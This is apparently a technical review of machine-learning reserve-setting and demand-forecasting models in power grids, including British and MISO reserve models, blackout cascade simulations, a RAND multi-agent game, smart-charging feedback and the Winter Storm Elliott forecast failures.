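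The test favoured the model in two ways. The Smith Institute had redefined the error, so the two methods had different targets. It also chose the test days at random from the whole period, so the model had usually trained on days from the same week, while the old tables were made before the season they covered. The old method's performance worsened from 2018 to 2021, but the model's did not. This may be because the model used current conditions, or only because it had trained on data from every year.

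The results for the old method's twenty worst periods are more encouraging. Ten of them fell on test days, and the model was short in only one of those ten, by 16 megawatts. It seems to have identified some dangerous days that the tables could not, although the new definition of error also changed how bad those days looked. At other times, the model had ten shortfalls of roughly 600 megawatts or more.

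The operator reported in 2022 that the model recommended about as much reserve as the old method. A year later it reported that an improved version recommended 380 megawatts less upward reserve, the kind that covers a shortage of power. Some of that difference may arise because the newer version leaves out sudden plant trips. The rest comes from the trade in the worked example, as the operator now planned to use at least part of the improvement to hold less reserve.

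A stricter test suggests that the smaller reserve carried more risk than intended. Kalair (2024), in a follow-up also titled *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, trained the models only on data from before each test period, as the operator would have to. The target was still a shortfall in 0.3% of half-hours. Kalair measured the savings against an equivalent model with fixed reserve levels, then tested whether extra data improved the models. The first three rows below show the standard models for upward reserve. The last three show the 11 a.m. model with extra data, assuming the operator could forecast that data perfectly.

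| Model | Half-hours short | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours ahead | 0.6% | 266 MW |
| Day ahead, run at 8 a.m. | 0.8% | 355 MW |
| Day ahead, run at 11 a.m. | 1.1% | 541 MW |
| 11 a.m., with carbon intensity | 2.1% | 882 MW |
| 11 a.m., with the mix of wind, imports and other supply | 0.5% | 388 MW |
| 11 a.m., with European weather | 0.5% | 12 MW |

Reserve fell short at least twice as often as intended under all three standard models, and nearly four times as often under the one that saved the most. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kalair's statement that the project saved reserve while keeping to the operator's accepted risk. In several experiments, Kalair attributes an extra saving directly to worse risk performance.

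If errors followed a bell curve, getting from 1.1% of half-hours down to 0.3% would take about 20% more reserve. On 3,000 megawatts, that is about 600 megawatts, more than the 541 saved. The true figure could be smaller or larger, because real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly and the fixed levels in the comparison may have missed the target too. Still, when a saving is measured at the wrong level of risk, part of it comes from accepting more risk rather than from the model.

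In the supply mix row, knowing how much wind and imported power would be on the grid reduced the risk to 0.5% and kept most of the saving. Better information can therefore improve both the risk and the saving, although the operator would have to forecast the mix and would lose some of the benefit.

### Is it in use, and what did it save?

The operator planned to introduce the model cautiously. According to NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*, the model would first run alongside the old method for up to a year. This trial had not begun in July 2023. As of February 2024, the operator planned to use the model to inform its purchases of a new product, Balancing Reserve, at day-ahead auctions. The operator started with a flat 400 megawatts in each half-hour and intended to move in stages to a fully dynamic amount.

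It is less clear whether and when the model went live. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, the project's own page, gives March 2024 as its end date and doesn't mention live use. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes a possible saving of over 300 megawatts once the model is live. But NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2025) reports that the national model has already saved hundreds of megawatts per half-hour. The model had probably begun to influence reserve by mid-2025, though NESO gives no start date and no count of shortfalls since then. Both would help in judging whether smaller reserves contributed to Britain's low-frequency event of June 2026, which a later section examines.

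The 2025 document also mentions £368 million in reduced balancing and reserve-setting costs, but the model cannot have produced this saving by setting reserve in the control room. NESO attributes the saving to the first period of its business plan. Energy Live News' *UK grid balancing costs drop by £1.4bn* (2024) dates the start of the second period to April 2023, so the first ended before the model's trial run began. The figure presumably covers a range of improvements, and it amounts to about 5% of the £6.9 billion that NESO spent on balancing in the first period.

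Total costs don't isolate the model's effect either. Balancing the grid cost £5.1 billion in the second period, but Energy Live News attributes the drop in its first year partly to cheaper wholesale power. NESO also credits at least £1.3 billion of savings in that period to several initiatives, including Balancing Reserve, but gives no separate figure for the model. The evidence for the model's everyday benefit is therefore a figure in megawatts, mostly from back-tests.

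NESO has since paid for a £700,000 project, now complete, to predict reserve needs region by region, which it describes in *Regional Reserve (DRS)*. A national total can look sufficient even when much of the reserve is behind a congested line and can't reach the shortage. NESO hopes regional predictions will save more, partly because a surplus in one region can offset a shortage in a neighbouring one.

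Forecast errors in different regions can offset each other and reduce the total reserve needed, but this benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated or power can't flow freely between the regions. Suppose two regions each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 700 megawatts. To keep the risk of a shortfall to 0.3%, each would need about 1,900 megawatts of reserve by itself, or 3,800 in total. If the errors are independent and power can flow freely between the regions, they need only 2,700 between them. If one storm pushes both forecasts off in the same direction, they need 3,800 again, and if it also cuts the line between them, neither region can help the other. The project's interim results showed that national conditions still significantly affected each region's needs.

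### MISO's dynamic reserve

MISO has used its model in operation for longer and has published a more awkward record. It uses the model mainly to set Short-Term Reserve, which is capacity that can respond within half an hour and covers errors that build up over up to three hours. MISO holds a separate reserve of about 2,000 megawatts for sudden plant failures.

*Short-Term Reserve Product in MISO* (Chen and Tsai, 2022) gives an example of the quantile rule. For the winter of 2022–23, MISO held between 3,500 and 4,300 megawatts of reserve on normal days, depending on the hour, to cover 97.14% of simulated needs. On days it expected to be tight, it added 800 megawatts to cover 99%. *MISO Uncertainty Management* (Wang, 2024) describes the machine-learning model that now predicts whether a day's risk will be low, medium or high. The model uses errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts, plant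 breakdowns, and changes in imports and exports.

MISO's model assigns each day a category, and the procedure sets the megawatts of reserve for that category. The British model recommends an amount directly, anywhere from 400 to 4,000 megawatts. MISO's approach limits the damage when the model misses a tight day. Under the 2022–23 levels, a tight day mislabelled as normal would have had 800 megawatts less than intended, but still the full normal reserve.

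The model did well in Winter Storm Heather in January 2024, flagging high risk. The cold and precipitation reminded MISO's staff of two earlier storms, Uri and Elliott, so they raised the addition from 900 megawatts to 1,600, enough to cover 99.7% of needs. This is weak evidence against the second hypothesis, since experienced staff went beyond the model's answer when conditions turned unusual, but it is only one case, and MISO chose to present it.

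The model performed worse in autumn 2025. MISO's operations report for the season, an exhibit in the Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, gives the model's accuracy as 92% overall and 0% on high-risk days. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* confirms that the model missed all six high-risk days.

Of the 84 days covered, 78 were not high-risk. If MISO counts only whether a day was high-risk or not, a rule that never predicted high risk would have been right 93% of the time, slightly more than the model's 92%. The average score also does not show that the model failed completely at predicting high-risk days, the task for which an operator most needs it.

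Six misses are a small sample, but a model that recognised two dangerous days in five, the break-even rate in the worked example, would miss six in a row only about 5% of the time. In that season's conditions, MISO's model therefore probably recognised too few dangerous days to make a smaller ordinary reserve safe. MISO had not necessarily reduced its ordinary reserve, since its scheme adds reserve to a normal level.

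The misses did no visible harm during a mild autumn, and MISO took no emergency action. But the *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025) by Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of MISO's market, reports that shortages of contingency reserve doubled, mostly between 5 and 7 p.m. It links them to the growth of solar power, which fades as evening demand rises, and doesn't attribute them to the risk model.

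MISO has since changed the method. The older version judged the whole day by its peak hour. *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO* (Ross, 2025) describes that version's prediction as deterministic, meaning it gives a single answer without probabilities. The newer version, presented in *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026), examines all 24 hours. On 16 March 2026 the risk was medium at the peak hour but high in nine earlier hours, so the newer version labelled the day high, whereas the older one would have labelled it medium.

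Campbell also notes that staff can see little of how much each factor contributed to the current model's labels. MISO plans to replace the model with separate ones whose probabilities staff can see, which would be closer to the British breakdowns. Until then, staff who disagree with a "low" label have little evidence to cite except their experience of past storms.

*Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) reports that the system has improved reliability and helped choose plants more efficiently. MISO is now extending the approach to the reserve that corrects imbalances within five minutes and to the reserve for fast changes in demand and renewable output. Each will have its own model. However, if those models use the same weather forecasts, one wrong forecast could leave several reserves too low at once.

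### Why a few years of records are not enough

A back-test like the British one contains less independent evidence about shortfalls than its size suggests. Its test days contained about 16,400 half-hours, and the model set too little reserve in about 70 of them. Evans and colleagues found that the error in one half-hour strongly predicts the error in the next, and many of the model's ten worst shortfalls were in adjacent half-hours. The 70 shortfalls might therefore come from only fifteen afternoons.

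The operator's accepted risk also refers to events, each of which can last several half-hours. A rate of one half-hour in 365 allows 48 half-hours of shortfall a year, which could be 48 separate shortfalls or one lasting a whole day. Suppose the operator wants no more than one event a year and counts four in just under four years. That count is consistent with true rates from one event every three and a half years to nearly three a year.

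There are even fewer data on the strange days. If there are two a year, four years of records contain eight. Even if the operator had no shortfall on any of them, the true chance of one on such a day could be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both 8.5% and 13.6% are well within that range. The choice of years also matters. MISO based its reserve for the winter of 2022–23 on records that ended in August 2022, so they did not include Winter Storm Elliott that December.

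An operator would need to observe about 210 strange days to tell a risk of 8.5% from one of 13.6% with reasonable confidence. At two a year, that would take more than a century, and the grid will change well before then. MISO's solar capacity, for example, grew by 47% in the year to autumn 2025.

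## Models of blackouts and of many AI-equipped operators

Operators can't wait a century to learn whether a smaller reserve is safe, so researchers simulate grids. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and their colleagues in the United States built some of the most influential simulations of how blackouts recur. Their models contain no AI, but they are relevant because they follow a grid over many simulated years and include how people rebuild it after a blackout and load it more heavily when there hasn't been one.

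### Why very large blackouts are fairly common

One line's failure can overload others, which may then fail too. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe such a cascade by $\lambda$, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

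failures in total. That is 2 failures when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of grid.

Heavier loading raises $\lambda$. In the group's simplest model, 1,000 identical components carry random loads, and each failure adds a little load to all the others. When the average load is 60% of the level at which a component fails, $\lambda$ is 0.5. It rises to 1 at 80% and 2 at 90%. Small events give little warning of the growing risk of total collapse. Across these three load levels, the share of disturbances that cause any failure rises from 39% to 63% to 86%, while the share that bring down all 1,000 components rises from practically zero to 80%.

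At the critical point, where $\lambda$ is 1, the probability of a cascade with $s$ failures is roughly proportional to $s^{-1.5}$. This is a power law with a heavy tail, which means that very large cascades are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Records of real blackouts in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China follow similar power laws, with exponents between 1.3 and 2.0.

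With a power-law exponent of 1.6, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts are a quarter as common as blackouts above 100 megawatts. If cost is proportional to size, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts cost about two and a half times as much in total as those of 100 to 1,000. With an exponent of 2.0, the two groups cost the same. Independent failures would produce a roughly exponential distribution instead. If the average blackout were 100 megawatts, only about one in 8,000 of those above 100 megawatts would then exceed 1,000.

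### How preventing small blackouts can cause large ones

Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids come to operate near a critical point without anyone choosing it. In their account, demand grows by about 2% a year and uses up the grid's spare capacity. Blackouts become more frequent, and engineers strengthen the lines involved. If blackouts then become rare, there is less reason to spend money on new lines, and growing demand uses up the spare capacity again. Demand growth and the upgrades that follow blackouts together keep the grid near the critical point, a process that physicists call self-organised criticality.

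The group tested this idea with a model called OPA, after the three institutions that developed it. It repeats a simple cycle:

1. All loads grow slightly, and lines fail at random.
2. An optimisation program rearranges generation to serve customers, cutting them off only if it has to.
3. Each overloaded line fails with a fixed probability. If any do, the program rearranges generation again, until no more lines fail.
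4. If customers lost power, the lines involved get slightly more capacity.

The model also adds power plants when spare generation runs low. Average line loading settles at about 70% without anyone setting that target, and the sizes of the simulated blackouts resemble those in North American records.

In *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson used this model to test what happens when operators get better at handling small problems. As Dobson and colleagues describe it, they took a standard test grid with 118 nodes and prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small outages became less frequent, as intended, but after the grid had readjusted, large ones were more frequent than without the measure. Small blackouts had been prompting upgrades, so with fewer of them the grid became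 more fragile. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and feed a huge one.

A decision aid that helps operators clear small overloads would work much like the measure in this experiment. If it also led utilities to put off new lines, the model would predict fewer small blackouts and, in time, more large ones. The harm would take years to appear, because demand would first have to grow enough to use up the spare capacity. Data from the tool's first few years would therefore show mostly the benefit.

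This depends on what prompts upgrades. In OPA, lines get more capacity only after a real blackout. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers also respond, though less intensely, to near misses and simulated blackouts. Software that finds dangerous situations in simulation could therefore replace the warnings that small blackouts used to provide, but only if utilities spend money to prevent blackouts that have not happened.

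A later study with an extended version of the same model found no such trade-off. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) simulated a grid with 400 nodes and 617 lines in five-minute steps, with sudden bursts of demand at random places. Smart devices postponed these bursts when total demand was high and made up for them at random times when it was low. When the bursts were fairly small, the devices kept blackouts about as rare as on a grid without bursts. Medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common, but the largest did not. With larger bursts, the devices still reduced the number of blackouts, but more of the remaining blackouts happened at night and in the early morning.

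The two measures probably had different effects because the devices in the 2020 study moved demand to hours when the lines had spare capacity, leaving average line loading about the same, while the 2003 measure let overloaded lines stay in service, which removed a reason to strengthen them. Predictive AI could help an operator charge batteries before a difficult evening, which would resemble the 2020 case, but it could also lead the operator to run lines closer to their limits, as in the 2003 case.

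### Other explanations for the heavy tail

OPA is a heavily simplified model. It treats voltage as uniform and leaves out the timing of events and many of the ways real cascades spread. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the model's equilibrium.

In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen challenged the self-organised criticality theory of blackouts using the same North American database as its supporters. The theory implies that the gaps between blackouts should follow an exponential distribution, but the records, which cover 646 blackouts over 19 years, contain too many long gaps. Weron and Simonsen also found that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August, although earlier work had reported no seasonal pattern.

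These two findings may have the same cause. If blackouts are frequent in summer and rare in other seasons, the year as a whole will have more long gaps than a constant rate would produce. The long gaps are therefore fairly weak evidence against the feedback between demand and upgrades, though they show that the simple version of the theory is incomplete. Weron and Simonsen confirmed the heavy tail, with an exponent equivalent to 2.0 on the scale used above.

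Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer a simpler explanation for the power law in blackout sizes in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. City sizes also follow a power law, with an exponent close to that of blackouts when both are counted in people. If a few line failures split a grid into pieces, the piece with the largest city is likely to have the largest shortage. The variation in city sizes would then explain the large blackouts, without any history of grid growth and upgrades. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved a single split of this kind, whereas the cascade theory would suggest many small steps.

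If this explanation is right, a heavy tail is no evidence that preventing small blackouts causes large ones. Heavier loading is still risky, though. In Nesti and colleagues' formula, letting lines run at up to 90% of their emergency limits in normal operation, instead of 70%, makes blackouts above any given large size about 40% more frequent, even if cascades follow the same paths as before. They doubt that stronger lines are the best remedy, because strengthening lines lowers this frequency only modestly, and suggest helping customers get through a blackout with local generation and storage.

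Another theory is that power laws come from good engineering. If engineers spend a limited budget where it prevents the most damage, many small failures and a few very large ones remain. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) finds that the pattern of outage durations may fit this theory better than self-organised criticality.

Since several mechanisms produce the same tail, counting blackouts by size cannot show which one is responsible. A more direct test of the feedback would check whether utilities spend less on upgrades after years with few blackouts, and whether they do so after adopting software that makes blackouts less frequent.

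### RAND's game of generators and aggregators

The blackout models treat everyone who runs a grid as one optimisation program, but many companies make separate decisions, and some will adopt AI before others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) examine what happens to the whole grid as adoption spreads in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND.

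They adapted a game published in 2020 by Wang, Du, Ye and He. It has two types of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and bear the cost. Load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on and earn revenue from it. Every player also pays a penalty when total supply and demand differ. The measure of total welfare is roughly

$$\phi = \sum_{\text{aggregators}} U_i(P_i) - \sum_{\text{generators}} C_i(P_i) - k\,\big|\text{demand} + \text{losses} - \text{supply}\big|$$

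where $P_i$ is the power that player $i$ produces or consumes, $U_i$ is an aggregator's benefit, $C_i$ is a generator's cost, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty.

At each step, some players lose their communications and one player gets a turn. If that player is still connected, it chooses a new amount of power and everyone else stays put. The player doesn't always choose the best option. It picks action $a$ with a probability given by the softmax rule:

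$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the player's payoff from action $a$, given what the others are doing, and a higher $T$ means the player favours better options more strongly. An action with a payoff 2 units below the best is chosen about 14% as often as the best action when $T$ is 1, and 0.25% as often when $T$ is 3.

Tapia and colleagues gave some players AI and tested four possible advantages separately. Players with AI could:

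- choose among all possible actions, while the others could choose only actions close to their present one;
- take turns more often, to represent faster decisions;
- lose communications half as often;
- use a higher $T$, and so pick the best action more reliably.

For each advantage, they gave AI to between 1 and 12 players of each type, and also tried giving it to only one type. They ran every combination 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

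As adoption grew, welfare rose quickly and then stayed steady with three of the four advantages. Only the wider choice of actions caused problems, and its results were less simple. The maximum possible welfare in this game is close to zero, so values further below zero are worse.

| Players who can choose any action | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| None | Steady at about −970,000 |
| One of each type | Rises slowly to about −15,000 |
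| A few of each type | Rises faster, to about −16,000 |
| Many of each type | Rises fastest, but more runs fall towards about −4,500,000 |

A little adoption was therefore much better than none. With no unrestricted players, the grid settled about 60 times further below the maximum than with a few. But an unrestricted player occasionally makes a very bad choice, such as a huge jump in output, and the next player may be unable to compensate for it. Players restricted to nearby actions can make only small mistakes, which others can correct, and a majority of them buffers the grid against the large ones. When few of them remain, one large mistake can follow another until the grid reaches the worse state.

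### How far to trust the RAND result

The result depends on players making random poor choices from a very wide range of actions. Suppose one action is the best, and each poor action is chosen a thousandth as often. With 10 poor actions available, the player makes a poor choice about 1% of the time. With 1,000, it does so half the time. Having more options therefore makes the player choose worse, which is an odd way to represent better AI. Real dispatch software normally picks the action it calculates to be best, and its mistakes come from wrong inputs or a wrong model of the grid. Real power plants also can't jump from low to full output in one step, so they already have some of the restriction that stabilized the game.

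A more serious problem is that Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game before they changed it. Like Wang and colleagues, they found a stable state far below zero, but they also found the much better state near zero, which Wang and colleagues did not. Their main finding is that widespread AI makes the grid fall from the better state to the worse one. If the better state exists only because their code or parameters differ from the original, that fall may not occur in the original game.

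The mathematics of the game gives another reason for doubt. When one player changes its action, its own payoff and total welfare change by the same amount, because both include the same penalty. In games of this kind, if every player can choose any action, the long-run share of time the grid spends in a given state is proportional to $e^{T\phi}$. With a high enough $T$, the grid should therefore spend nearly all its time close to the best state, and full adoption should do well. Yet in the attempted replication, where every player had the full range of actions, no run that reached the worse state recovered. The runs may have been too short, since with at least 24 players taking turns, each would have had about 40 turns or fewer on average. $T$ may also have been too low, or the code may contain an error.

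The text is also unclear about how much adoption is too much. It attributes the graph with the best results to three adopters of each type in one place and to six in another, so six of each type is either the best level tested or enough to make some runs unstable.

Tapia and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the game has no overloaded lines or cascades, so its worst state is an inefficient grid rather than a blackout. The study offers little evidence about how real AI would affect the risk of large failures. Its most useful point is that a trial with a few adopters may not show what happens when nearly everyone adopts, which is true whether or not the game is accurate. The study also suggests that limiting the size of the software's actions makes mistakes easier to correct. This is plausible, and a later section on safeguards discusses it.

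### When many operators share the same model

In RAND's game, each player's mistakes are independent. Real operators may buy forecasts from the same company or train similar models on similar data, and then be wrong at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI in financial markets, cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is better for each user individually.

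On a grid, this could happen because areas whose forecasts err together need more reserve, as in the earlier example of two regions. If $N$ areas each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two areas' errors is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the combined error is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{N\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}$$

Ten areas that each use their own model might have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts each and a correlation of 0.2 between areas. Their combined error would then have a standard deviation of about 2,100 megawatts. If all ten switched to one better model that cut each area's standard deviation to 320 megawatts but raised the correlation to 0.7, the combined figure would rise to about 2,700. Each area would see a 20% improvement in its own records, but the group would need about 29% more reserve for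 the same level of risk. The shared model would have to cut each area's error by 38% to break even.

These correlations are invented, but studies of language models have measured some high ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors of AI forecasters on 50 questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy (70.2%). Errors still had a correlation of about 0.4 between models from different companies, which makes ten such models equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

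A model that predicts megawatts from weather and past demand is very different from a language model that answers questions, so these figures don't carry over directly. Neighbouring areas also had correlated errors long before AI because they share the same weather, so the important quantity is how much a shared model adds to that correlation. Each operator's own accuracy figures would not show this, but operators could estimate it from existing records by comparing how often neighbouring areas were wrong in the same direction before and after they adopted similar software.

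### When many devices respond to the same signal

Automated devices can also cause problems when they all take the same sensible action at once. Carreras and colleagues describe earlier simulations of devices, such as fridges and boilers, that postpone their work when the grid's frequency is outside its normal range. The devices reduced small and medium swings in frequency but made large ones more likely, because many of them later caught up on their postponed work together, even though they restarted at random times. This is the pattern the first hypothesis predicts, although the devices followed a simple rule and used no AI. In later simulations, groups of devices communicated so that some switched on as others switched off, and the large swings almost disappeared.

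Electric cars are a bigger concern. Many owners will soon have software that charges the car when power is cheapest, and if the cheapest hour is the same for everyone, all the cars may charge then. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 38 simulations of price-responsive charging, almost all of which produced a new peak in demand. But 34 of the 38 assumed that charging doesn't affect the price. Millions of cars charging in a cheap hour would make that hour more expensive, and some would move to other hours.

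Hirth simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of which had a car that charged at up to 11 kilowatts. The wholesale price depended mainly on the cube of the demand left after wind and solar output, so a 10% rise in that demand would raise the price by about a third. Smart charging raised the local peak by 260% when prices were fixed in advance, but by only 5% when prices responded to the charging.

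Both figures leave out the growth in peak demand that would match the 18% the cars add to electricity use. With that growth included, the peak with responsive prices would be roughly 24% higher, which is the increase the local transformer would have to carry. That is still far below the figures in most earlier studies. Clusters of cars remain a problem, because a wealthy suburb full of them barely affects the national price and gets little of the benefit.

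*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) found the same pattern for home batteries. In simulations where half of households had a battery, the local peak rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive prices. The paper also cites a randomised trial in Britain with 708 installations in low-income households, whose tariff was always cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Their imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the old evening peak. The trial resembles the fixed-price simulations because a tariff with fixed hours gives customers no reason to spread their imports across the cheap period.

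The reassuring results depend on good forecasts. Households usually see the next day's prices before their batteries respond, and those prices then stay fixed. The prices therefore reflect the charging only if electricity retailers or traders predict it and include it in their bids. They have a financial incentive, because a retailer that buys too little must pay for the shortfall at short notice. Hirth's simulations assume they predict it correctly, but the paper on cars mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not.

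If the batteries are all alike, charging can jump back and forth between hours without ever settling, even with an attentive retailer. When one hour is slightly cheaper, all the batteries charge then. The retailer expects this the next time and bids accordingly, which makes that hour the most expensive, so the batteries move to another hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar cycle in a hypothetical retail market, where AI agents shopping for customers all switch to the cheapest supplier, push up its price and then switch to the next one. Differences between batteries, or a contract that lets the retailer control them directly, would help prevent the jumps in charging.

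These studies mostly concern overloaded local equipment, which is a smaller danger than a blackout across a whole grid. But large numbers of cars could also matter nationally. About 180,000 cars starting to charge at 11 kilowatts each would add 2,000 megawatts of demand, as much as the separate reserve that MISO holds for sudden plant failures. If they all started within a few seconds, the effect on frequency would be like losing that much generation. Hirth's simulation of cars works in hourly steps, so it cannot show such a jump. Random delays of a few minutes would spread out the starts, if the companies that write the charging software include them.

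## How forecasts fail without warning

A demand forecast looks the same on an operator's screen whether the model behind it was trained on a thousand similar days or none. Somebody will probably notice if the program crashes, but if it keeps producing plausible numbers that are far too low, operators find out only when demand passes the forecast. In December 2022, PJM's forecasts were wrong by about 9,000 megawatts on two consecutive days.

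### Distribution shift

Training minimises a model's average penalty on past data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, $x_i$ for the inputs on a past occasion, $y_i$ for the demand that followed, and $\ell$ for the penalty. Rare conditions contribute little to this sum. Three years of data contain about 1,095 days but only three Christmas Eves, so an error of 9,000 megawatts on one of them adds about 8 megawatts to the average error. Conditions that never occurred in the data add nothing, so training does not correct the model's errors on them.

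Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. The inputs may be new, as when the weather is colder than on any day in the training data, or the demand that goes with familiar inputs may have changed. Training on a longer history helps with unusual weather because the data is more likely to include something similar, but it also gives more weight to a time when customers used power differently.

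In the spring of 2020, the pandemic changed customers' habits while the weather stayed ordinary. A chart of April demand in PJM's mid-Atlantic region marks the pandemic's effect (PJM, 2023). Models that use recent demand as an input can adapt to such a change, but only partly. Suppose a model gives equal weight to the normal demand for the date and to yesterday's demand. If demand drops by 10% and stays there, the forecast is too high by 10% of normal demand on the first day and by 5% on every later day until somebody retrains the model. An operator who saw the error halve overnight could easily conclude that the model had adjusted.

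### Winter Storm Elliott

On 14 December 2022, the US National Weather Service predicted severe cold for the days before Christmas. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, found that at the worst moment of the storm, 90,500 megawatts of generation had failed unexpectedly. Operators in the southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate disconnection in the history of the eastern grid.

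The investigators checked the peak-demand forecasts that eight operators made one to four days ahead for 23 and 24 December. Only 8 of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of these operators normally aim for 3% or less. Because nearly all the neighbouring operators underestimated demand, those that ran short had trouble buying power from each other.

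PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how one operator's forecast went wrong. PJM buys weather forecasts from three companies, feeds them into a suite of models trained on three years of data, and combines the results, weighting some more than others. PJM's briefing from the following October lists neural networks, including one meant for sudden weather changes, and pattern-matching programs that find similar past days. Staff adjust the combined forecast by hand.

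On Thursday 22 December, staff raised the forecast peak for Friday from 124,600 megawatts to about 127,000. On Friday morning demand ran below the forecast, and staff concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again on Saturday. The cold then arrived, and in some places the temperature fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, according to S&P Global, compared with a previous PJM record of 22.

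| Hour ending | Demand (MW) | Plant outages (MW) | Forecast peak for the day (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 a.m. | 88,237 | 13,449 | 126,968 |
| Friday 1 p.m. | 115,048 | 24,032 | 126,968 |
| Friday 4 p.m. | 119,375 | 28,351 | 126,968 |
| Friday 6 p.m. | 130,856 | 33,040 | 126,968 |
| Friday 10 p.m. | 133,096 | 36,054 | 126,968 |
| Saturday 1 a.m. | 124,757 | 38,368 | 121,723 |
| Saturday 3 a.m. | 121,487 | 40,243 | 121,723 |
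| Saturday 6 a.m. | 122,172 | 46,036 | 121,723 |
| Saturday 5 p.m. | 120,183 | 47,310 | 121,723 |

Demand rose by about 11,500 megawatts in two hours on Friday afternoon and passed the forecast peak for the day. It reached 136,010 megawatts, 9,000 more than forecast. Just after midnight, demand was already higher than the forecast for any hour of Saturday. Saturday's peak of 131,113 megawatts was 9,400 above the forecast.

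The overnight error also left PJM with very little stored hydroelectric power for the Saturday morning peak. Demand usually falls at night, and PJM uses the spare power to pump water uphill into reservoirs, which generate electricity in the morning. That night the lowest demand was about 40,000 megawatts higher than on the same date in any of the previous ten years, so PJM could not refill the reservoirs.

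### Why the cold and the holiday misled the models

PJM's training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included no cold like that of December 2022. It also included no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016. Two of the three Decembers in the data fell during the pandemic, though PJM doesn't list this among the causes of its error. MISO had a similar gap, telling S&P Global that no December day in its records came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December. Its forecast for that day was 5,900 megawatts too low.

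Holidays normally reduce demand because schools and businesses close. PJM had forecast too much demand at Christmas in earlier years and had improved its procedures to correct for this. The correction made sense for a mild Christmas, but in extreme cold most operators did not see the usual holiday drop, perhaps because families were heating their homes all day while empty buildings still needed enough heat to keep pipes from freezing. A model can learn that cold raises demand and that holidays lower it, but it needs examples of very cold holidays to learn their combined effect.

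Demand also responds differently to deep cold than to ordinary cold. Heat pumps switch to electric resistance heating, which uses far more power. FERC and NERC report that a home's hourly demand at minus 10 degrees Fahrenheit can be four times what it is at 32. When the temperature drops sharply, heaters that normally switch on and off run continuously. PJM looked for a large shift to electric heating in its region and found none, but existing heaters may still have behaved in ways that were absent from its models' training data.

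Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures. The forecasts were still wrong, so even a perfect temperature forecast would not have corrected them.

Staff judgment made PJM's error somewhat worse. Thursday's preliminary forecast put Saturday's peak at 124,000 megawatts. If PJM had kept that forecast, the error would have been about 7,100 megawatts instead of 9,400. A presentation hosted by ESIG, an association of grid engineers and planners, shows that at 5:45 a.m. on Friday, the forecast for 8 a.m. on Saturday was 8.6% too low.

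### How much the forecasts mattered

PJM had scheduled far more capacity than it expected to need. On Friday it counted on about 158,000 megawatts, enough to leave roughly 22,000 to spare at the actual peak if the plants had worked. But by Saturday morning some 47,000 megawatts were unavailable. About 24% of PJM's generation had failed, compared with the 5% to 10% that recent cold spells had suggested. PJM came close to cutting off customers but did not have to.

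FERC and NERC conclude that accurate demand forecasts alone could not have made up for the failed plants. The two operators with the smallest forecast errors on 24 December were Santee Cooper in South Carolina and a pair of Kentucky utilities that run one grid. Both had added a margin to their forecasts in case the models were wrong, but still had to cut off customers during the storm.

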